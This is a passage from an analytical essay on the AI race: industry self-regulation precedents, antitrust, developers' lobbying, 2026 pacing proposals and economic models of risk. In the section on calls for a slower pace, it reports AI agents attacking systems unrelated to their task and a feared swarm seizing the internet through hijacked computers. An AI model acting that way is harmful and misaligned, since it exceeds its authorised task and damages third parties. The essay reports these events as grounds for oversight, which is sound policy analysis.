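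Before the campaign, companies had competed by hinting that their brands were less harmful, which reminded smokers that cigarettes might be dangerous. The companies benefited more from presenting a united front. Cigarette sales had been falling but recovered, and millions of customers died of smoking-related diseases.

Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in the 1990s when it settled with several states and admitted that smoking causes cancer. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close their joint research and lobbying groups. The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers. In 2006, a federal judge found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

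### Why courts distrust the safety argument

An industry that polices itself needs a way to punish cheats, but punishment by rivals can look like a cartel. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason Responsible Care relied on gentle pressure. Antitrust law, which protects the public from harmful agreements between companies, can therefore also weaken useful ones.

The leading American case on this point is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The argument has some merit, since few clients can tell whether a bridge design is sound.

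The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true, holding that antitrust law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". An industry that thinks competition makes it dangerous has to get an exemption from Congress.

Judges have good reason to reject safety as a defense. The American carmakers, the German carmakers and the tobacco companies all described at least part of their cooperation as research or technical work. If judges accepted the defense, any cartel could claim it, and judges would often have to rely on the industry's own experts to check the claim. But the rule also applies to companies whose fears are justified. Two AI companies that promised each other three more months of testing would be agreeing to keep a product from their customers, and they could not defend the agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous.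 Chatbot subscribers made a similar complaint in a 2026 lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown.

Companies can still usually share test methods or publish voluntary standards. In the diesel case, the Commission told the carmakers that some of their joint work had been acceptable, such as standardizing the opening for filling the AdBlue tank. Governments can also turn a safety standard into law, so that companies don't have to enforce it on each other. The NRC does something like this for INPO by requiring plants to train their staff properly and relying on INPO to accredit the training.

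One test of an agreement is whether a company could break it by being safer. A nuclear plant that exceeds INPO's standards breaks no agreement, but a German carmaker that cleaned its exhaust more than the carmakers had agreed to would have. By this test, a pause in AI development looks more like INPO's standards, because a company would break it by continuing development. But companies could also use a pause to keep prices high or shut out newcomers, so somebody outside the industry would need to watch how they used it.

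### Which conditions AI companies meet

Three conditions help explain why some of these agreements served the public and others didn't: whether an accident at one company hurts the rest, whether an outsider can punish a company that cheats, and whether the companies pay for most of the harm they cause.

| Case | One company's failure hurts the rest | Outside enforcement | Harm returns to the companies | Effect on the public |
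|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes | Strong | Much of it | Probably much safer |
| Chemical accidents | Yes | Some | Much of it | Probably somewhat safer |
| Chemical pollution | Partly | Weak where pollution was legal | Little | No better, perhaps worse |
| Smog | Little | Weak at first | Little | Probably worse |
| Diesel exhaust | Little | Only up to the legal limit | Little | Worse |
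| Tobacco | Yes | Weak for decades | Only after decades | Much worse |

These are rough judgments about a few famous cases, so they can't show how much each condition matters. But the tobacco case shows that shared exposure isn't enough to make companies police themselves. Bad news about one brand hurt every company, which gave them a reason to hide the danger together. Nuclear operators would have found that harder, because the NRC had its own inspectors and a meltdown is difficult to conceal.

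AI companies partly meet the condition of shared exposure, since a disaster at one could make the public lose trust in all of them. However, they don't insure each other as nuclear plants do, and after a smaller accident, customers might switch to a rival. Barnett and King cite evidence that one company's trouble can hurt or help its rivals, even when they compete fiercely. As an example of harm, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more value than those of the company making the recall.

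Outside enforcement is much weaker for AI than for nuclear power. An American company needs a license to run a reactor but not to run a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023 to share safety research, was closer to Responsible Care's workshops than to INPO's graded inspections. Developers would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their models for two weeks, so an AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who don't work for competitors.

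AI developers, like chemical companies, suffer from some of the harms they cause but not others. They have good reason to help each other prevent model theft and deleted files, which cost them money. Human extinction would kill them too, but they couldn't learn from it as the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island. They escape most of the harm from scams and lost jobs, so joint action on those problems is more likely to resemble the carmakers' united front.

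Governments could make developers share more of the risk. A law like the Price-Anderson Act could require each developer to carry its own insurance and to help pay any claim that exceeds another developer's coverage. Careful companies would then lose money if they ignored a reckless one. But they would need inspectors with the power to stop the reckless company, or they would just be paying for its mistakes. Such a law also wouldn't cover lost jobs, because nobody could sue over them.

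## Whether AI developers want to be bound

A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that makes everyone wait. With the payoffs in the first section, such a rule would raise each company's payoff from 1 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma but cut it from 2 to 1 in the deadlock. Companies race in both games, so their attitude to a binding rule is one of the few things outsiders could use to tell which game they are in.

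Matthew Barnett suggested this test in 2025, in the discussion of Sharpe's post. He argued that if AI companies preferred collective restraint but felt they had to race, they would support measures to slow everyone down while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no company lobbying for slower progress internationally, which suggested to him that the companies didn't want collective restraint.

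The test can mislead in both directions. A trapped company might still oppose a rule that leaves out its most important rivals. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in the same discussion that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less room for safety work. He preferred an international agreement that each government would enforce on its own companies. And a company that isn't trapped might support a rule because it would hurt its competitors more than itself.

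### A safety bill in California

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was an early chance to see how developers would react to a binding rule. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so no large American developer could have gained on the others by ignoring it.

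OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, including one that would prevent the state from suing over poor precautions before a catastrophe had happened. After the legislature made some of these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it, but he vetoed it.

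A company that wanted to escape a race should have liked much of this bill. But the bill didn't limit how fast anyone could develop AI, and a Chinese developer could have avoided it by staying out of California, so a company could oppose it and still want an international slowdown.

OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules is easier to check. In March 2025, the company proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and work with developers through a voluntary partnership. Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee in 2023 that the government license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Barnett's description therefore fit OpenAI well when he wrote it, although Anthropic was already more willing to accept rules.

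### Money on both sides

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The total combines money from two opposing camps, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation.

The larger camp is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from Stan, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

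| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz, venture capitalist | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million of a promised $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First |
| Anthropic | Millions, which may not go towards elections | A nonprofit linked to Public First |
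| Several OpenAI employees | More than $200,000 | A super PAC that opposes Leading the Future |

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

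People who feel trapped in a race don't normally give $25 million to defeat candidates who want to regulate it. These donations are therefore better evidence than the opposition to SB 1047 that the donors don't feel trapped. They are weaker evidence about the companies, because OpenAI described Brockman's involvement as personal, and Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm, not a frontier developer. A donor could also object to fifty different state laws and still accept a treaty with China.

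### The calls for a slower pace

In 2026, several developers began doing roughly what Barnett had said a trapped company would do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered a proposal Amodei made in June. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the speed of AI with that of political institutions, which he likened to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

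The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios reported. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is how someone in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would describe their situation.

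The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make pacing possible. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to slow down could all sign. The request is smaller than the one in Barnett's test, but it does concern the whole frontier and other countries, as his test required.

Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the software platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network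 of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

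Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on rivals or governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A binding rule offers the same thing to a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but coordinated pacing would also appeal to a leading developer that wanted to stay ahead.

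Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories, though rivals, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the slowdown.

In November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

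These proposals come closest to the lobbying that Barnett found missing. Support from the other companies is less specific. According to Yildirim, OpenAI backed two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI laboratories. Audits would also bind OpenAI's rivals, but a company can pass an audit without slowing down.

Developers may have changed their preferences since 2025 rather than hidden them until then. In the models of the race, players can move out of a deadlock as they come to see more danger. Amodei's account of his own views fits this. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI systems from the weak ones available then. If preferences did change, Barnett could have been right about most developers in 2025 and wrong about some of them a year later.

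### The race to the top

Anthropic has long claimed that it can improve its rivals' behavior by competing with them. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", which means showing that careful practices are possible and then using the market to spread them. The term doesn't refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In game theory terms, this raises the payoff for being careful, because a company that copies the practice gains recruits instead of only losing time.

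The evidence for this comes mostly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it. The mechanism is plausible, though, at least for practices that job candidates, customers or journalists can see and value. A slower pace is harder to spread this way, because a company that slows down enough to lose its lead becomes less attractive to the people whose choices are supposed to influence its rivals.

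Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The strategy therefore reduces risk only if the benefit of the leader's example outweighs the harm from the faster pace. Suppose the example cuts the industry's chance of causing a catastrophe by a fifth, while the faster pace raises it by half. A 10% risk becomes 12%. If the faster pace raises it by only a tenth, the risk falls to 8.8%. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company that enjoys being in front could easily misjudge them.

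Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can run the race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence while doing less to speed up the field. Amodei points to the company's record, saying that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but not always.

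### What companies did without waiting

A company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma gains nothing by holding back alone, so developers' actions before their rivals agreed to anything are worth examining.

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, though it can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

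Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can restrain the companies they work in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. An AI evaluator might also earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, and would have good reason to apply for one of their jobs. Karpf thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

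METR's published work suggests that capture is not complete. In October, METR called one of Anthropic's risk reports "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for estimating how fast the company was progressing, saying that it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but it means that the competition evaluators are supposed to help control also limits what they can tell the public. Anthropic can presumably also end METR's access, since it invited METR in.

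Evaluators could provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires. A developer that admits them gives up some privacy and management time, but this doesn't by itself make it fall behind its competitors. Other steps may have required larger sacrifices. OpenAI's partial pause in August delayed some of its work. According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's initial public offering. Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause set OpenAI back, and companies also delay public offerings for ordinary financial reasons.

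### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

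In early December, the White House set deadlines. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord is weak evidence that anyone wants to be bound. None of its main terms limits how fast a company can develop AI. A voluntary promise can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, though the auditors' findings might help in a stag hunt. The accord also includes Meta, whose chief executive was not among the four who endorsed a slower pace in September, but the fact that it requires so little probably explains this better than a change of mind does.

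Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. That change could make the framework a better test of whether developers want to be bound. Companies that fear being undercut by careless rivals should support it, because they have already promised to bear the costs.

### Subscribers go to court

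Within a week of the September calls, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

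The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Four chief executives can praise the same idea in public without having agreed to anything, and American law allows rivals to reach the same decision separately. If critics are right that the September statements were only talk, the plaintiffs will struggle to find anything illegal. The suit also illustrates how customers who pay for the best available model may lose something from a slowdown, even if other members of the public want one.

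Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and argue that safety talks could happen without it. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense given how carmakers and tobacco companies used joint research. Guidance might be enough to let developers share test results, but an agreement not to train a larger model for a year would probably need government permission or a law.

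AI developers can also lobby together for a legal speed limit on AI development, without an antitrust exemption. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Antitrust risk is a fair excuse for not agreeing privately to a pause, but it does not explain a failure to support legislation.

### Reading the developers' motives

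Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that if someone can invent the technology, someone will. This would explain why the industry's leaders ask for pacing but not an indefinite pause.

Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A leader could want a slowdown without caring about safety.

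| | Leader's revenue | Laggard's revenue | Spending by each | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 55 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| They slow down together | 65 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 20 |

Slowing down preserves the leading developer's advantage and saves it money. A developer that is behind also spends less, but it loses its chance to catch up. So we can infer little about a leader's motives from its support for slowing down, while a laggard needs some other reason to support it, such as fear of a catastrophe.

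The support of OpenAI, Google and xAI is therefore some evidence against the idea that pacing only protects Anthropic. It doesn't rule out that all four companies are protecting themselves against newcomers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei advised governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", and some bills try to shield small companies by applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But according to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them compliance costs.

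Parts of Amodei's plan would be odd choices for a company trying only to protect itself, which would more naturally ask for one national rulebook and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws and says states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harms they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations. But he can't decide what Congress passes, so he has given up little so far by stating these positions.

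A more cynical possibility is that the calls for restraint are only talk. They make companies look responsible, and they may delay stricter rules written by others. Musk's record shows how hard this is to rule out. In March 2023, he incorporated xAI and then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. This looks hypocritical, but it also fits Barnett's description of a trapped company, which would ask for a general slowdown while going as fast as it can.

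Public endorsements of pacing are weak evidence because a developer would probably make them whether it was trapped or only talking. Suppose a trapped developer would endorse pacing 90% of the time, and one that was only talking would do so 80% of the time. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, an endorsement would raise the probability of a trap only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose 70% of trapped developers would lobby hard for a specific bill with a real speed limit, but only 20% of the others would. Seeing a developer do this would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a vote on a bill would be more informative than another open letter.

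### Employees, executives and investors

Asking what "the company" wants can hide large disagreements within it. In June 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about how Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company, and that he had no plans to give it more money. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives staff much of the credit. But public hostility to AI had also made the network a liability by then, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved alone.

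Employees appear more willing than their employers to accept limits. They supported SB 1047 when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and over a thousand of them signed the July statement. But signing was voluntary, and we don't know how many colleagues declined. Employees also often own shares, and staff pressure can push a company towards speed as well as caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Some were loyal to him, and some stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

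Barnett thought Musk was unusual among executives in fearing what rivals would do with powerful AI, and that executives like Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella mostly wanted profits and market share. A treaty would relieve Musk's fear only if it bound the people he distrusts, while a more typical executive might care more about whether the treaty cut revenue.

Investors may be the least trapped in the race. If shareholders saw it as a prisoner's dilemma, they would expect to gain from everyone slowing down together, and AI stocks should have risen after the September calls. Martin reports that they fell instead. This suggests that many investors expect more profit if everyone develops AI quickly than if everyone develops it slowly, which makes the race closer to a deadlock for them. The evidence is limited, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the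 public, and suppliers such as chipmakers lose sales in a slowdown whether or not it helps developers. Prices may also have fallen because the warnings made a disaster or strict regulation seem more likely.

A chief executive can sincerely want a slowdown and still run a company whose owners don't want one. Frontier models cost so much to train that a developer can't ignore the people who pay for its computing power. An agreement among chief executives might not last if it disappointed investors.

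### Evidence that could settle it

The three readings lead to different predictions about what a developer will do when restraint starts to cost something.

| Situation | A trapped developer | A leader protecting its position | A developer that is only talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill with a speed limit nears a vote | Lobbies for it | Lobbies for a version that preserves its lead | Praises the aim and opposes the details |
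| The rule would let rivals catch up | Accepts it if it fears a catastrophe enough | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| The rule covers every serious rival, with inspections and penalties | Keeps to it willingly | Keeps to it while it is ahead | Looks for exemptions |

A rule that takes away the leader's advantage would be an especially useful test of Karpf's reading. Whether the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would do this depends on which models it covers. If every company had to wait equally long after each large advance, the order of the race would stay the same. But if less capable models were exempt, followers could gain ground each time the leader stopped. Anthropic's support for the second version would be hard to explain as self-protection.

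Political spending is also evidence of whether developers want to be bound. Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If OpenAI's leaders want binding rules, they could now spend as much on passing them as Brockman spent on a group that opposes them. Lobbying disclosures would help, but in the United States they mostly show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, not what it asked for.

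Internal documents would be even better evidence, because they could show whether executives discussed a common slowdown as something they wanted, as a way to hold back competitors, or as a message for the press. OpenAI's internal messages have revealed more about its president's political donations than the company's public statements did. If the antitrust suit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs may be able to demand similar records from all four companies.

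## The public as a bystander to the race

A developer may sincerely want binding limits but not the limits the public wants. The third step of the argument blames the coordination failure among developers for their conflict with the public, which assumes that developers and the public want the same limits. Most of the people AI affects make no decisions in the race, so an agreement among developers helps them only where they and the developers happen to want the same thing.

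People outside the companies have some power because they can vote, sue, cancel a subscription or object to a data center. But one cancelled subscription makes almost no difference, and a farmer in Kenya can't vote in the country where the developers are based.

### A bad employee or a bad neighbor

Economists have two standard ways to describe someone who harms others by pursuing their own interests. One is the principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and has different aims. A homeowner who pays a roofer by the day can't easily tell whether the job needs two weeks. The usual remedies are to pay for results, inspect the work, or hire someone else.

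This partly fits AI, since developers know far more about their models than anyone outside. But the public did not hire the developers and can't fire them. A company's executives answer to its shareholders, and an executive who served the shareholders perfectly might widen the gap between developers and the public. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark's recommendation system harms society because it does what Mark wants.

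Pollution is the better comparison. A factory's neighbors have no contract with it, and the remedies are taxes, legal limits and liability. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, AI developers could not escape human extinction. Another difference is that many of the people at risk from AI are also customers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots. The comparison still holds despite these differences, because drivers also breathe their own exhaust and still pollute more than the city's residents as a whole would like.

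The principal–agent problem arises again when the public asks its government to control the pollution. Voters can't easily judge whether officials are regulating AI well, and officials have their own reasons to please the industry. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly.

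### Numbers for the single-developer test

An invented example can illustrate how much of the gap would remain if all developers merged into one. Suppose that building advanced AI successfully is worth 1 to a developer and 0.1 to an average citizen, doom is worth −9 to each of them, and not building is worth 0 to both.

| Chance of doom | What a lone developer expects | What a citizen expects | Who wants to build |
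|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.90 | +0.009 | Both |
| 5% | +0.50 | −0.355 | Only the developer |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.72 | Neither |

At 5%, the developer has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for a net expected gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. The citizen faces the same expected loss of 0.45 but an expected gain of only 0.095. The developer builds even without a rival, so this conflict belongs to the interest part of the gap.

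At 20%, a lone developer would not build, so only rivalry could lead a developer to build. Suppose two developers are evenly matched and the loser of a race gains nothing. A developer that holds back while its rival builds expects −1.8. If it races, it has a 50% chance of winning, so it expects 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. Each therefore builds if it thinks the other will, though both would get 0 if neither did. An agreement not to build would give the citizen the outcome they want.

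By the threshold formula for the race between two countries, the developer's limit is a 10% chance of doom. The citizen's is about 1.1%. Rivalry explains building above 10%, and the difference in gains explains the conflict between 1.1% and 10%. Raising the citizen's benefit narrows that range:

| Citizen's benefit | Highest risk the citizen accepts | What the citizen expects at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
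| 0.1 | 1.1% | −0.355 |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | +0.025 |
| 1 | 10% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 18% | +1.45 |

At a 5% risk, the gap closes when the citizen's benefit reaches about 0.47. It closes at every level of risk only when the citizen gains as much as the developer. At a benefit of 2, the conflict reverses, and at risks between 10% and 18%, the citizen wants AI that a lone developer would refuse to build. Someone with a fatal illness might be in that position.

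The example assumes that doom is equally bad for the developer and the citizen. That is reasonable for extinction but not for lesser harms. If a wave of AI-assisted hacking meant a loss of 9 for a citizen but only 1 for the developer, a lone developer would accept any risk below 50%.

It also treats building as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer without rivals could take longer. Suppose the extra time would cut a 5% risk to 2%, and the delay has no downside. The citizen's expected value then rises from −0.355 to −0.082. Rivalry therefore accounts for about three quarters of the citizen's expected loss, even though the citizen would still object to building without it. So a pacing agreement could help the public a lot and still leave it opposed to what developers are doing.

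In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. They find that the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Firms get the timing wrong if they ignore some of the damage they do to others.

In a simple example, a technology would earn 10 this year but has a 20% chance of a flaw that will cause damage of 100 next year, unless a year of small trials reveals it first. Waiting costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20, so society should wait. A firm that would bear only a quarter of the damage expects to lose 5 by going ahead and 10 by waiting, so it goes ahead even if it has no competitors.

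Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. In the simple example, a technology that will be twice as powerful next year could do damage of 200, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 40 and still gives up only 10. They find that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because a limit that suits video games may be too loose for hospitals.

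### Where the remaining disagreement comes from

Unequal gains are the simplest reason the interests of AI developers and the public differ. But two people with identical gains can still disagree if one is more willing to gamble. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much they can disagree. In the first of its two models, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a small risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the risk.

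Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. They should go ahead with AI if growth divided by risk is above that ratio, and stop at once if it is below. With growth of 10% a year, the result is 10 if the annual risk is 1%, but only 5 if the risk is 2%. Few people claim to know the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, how long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years. That makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk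 of 4%.

Jones' second model has a one-time risk. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10%, or if it immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Two people who agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring 10% growth can disagree about building it without either being mistaken. When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, longer lives matter much more than extra money because a person can enjoy only so much consumption in a year. A developer who expects AI to double the human lifespan and a citizen who expects only cheaper goods will therefore differ greatly in how much risk they would accept.

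Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. With γ at 2 and a risk of 2% a year, the average American should refuse. By the same formula, someone living on half as much should accept the gamble for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. This assumes that poor people's consumption grows as fast as everyone else's, which is far from certain.

This complicates the earlier comparison between a founder and a nurse, which counted a dollar as equally valuable to both. With γ at 2, and leaving aside ordinary growth, an average American would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of death for unlimited wealth. Someone who already spends $10 million a year would accept only about one in 1,750, because more money would benefit them so little. Most heads of AI companies are already rich, so money alone poorly explains why they would take larger risks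 than the public would. To justify the 1 in the single-developer test, their gains would have to include power, fame, a longer life, or keeping a rival they distrust from winning.

AI developers may also see less risk or more benefit in AI than the public does. In 2024, Pew asked the American public and about 1,000 AI experts working in the United States some of the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. These experts were not all developers, and their optimism may come from knowing more, from having more to gain, or from having chosen the field because they were optimistic. However, more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little, so expertise doesn't necessarily make people want fewer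 rules.

Differences in belief matter more when anyone can act alone. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of five well-meaning developers has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. The most optimistic developer decides for everybody, even if none of them is selfish or in a hurry.

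They suggest that each developer could give weight to the others' judgments, for instance by going ahead only if most of them would. An agreement that bound developers to such a rule would remove this part of the gap, so under the single-developer test this part counts as rivalry, even though nobody is racing. But the rule can't correct an error that most developers share. If people who fear AI tend not to start AI companies, a majority vote among the founders will still lean towards building.

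A reverse curse also arises when anyone can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides whether it goes ahead. Requiring every government to approve new medical AIs would probably stop some very good ones.

Finally, people have different ideals. Some want humanity to stay much as it is, and others hope that AI will transform it. Caring about future generations can lower or raise the risk a person would accept. When Jones gives future people more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too. Many people would take the 91% figure as evidence against the model's ethics. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many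 people's instincts differ.

### Disagreement and consent

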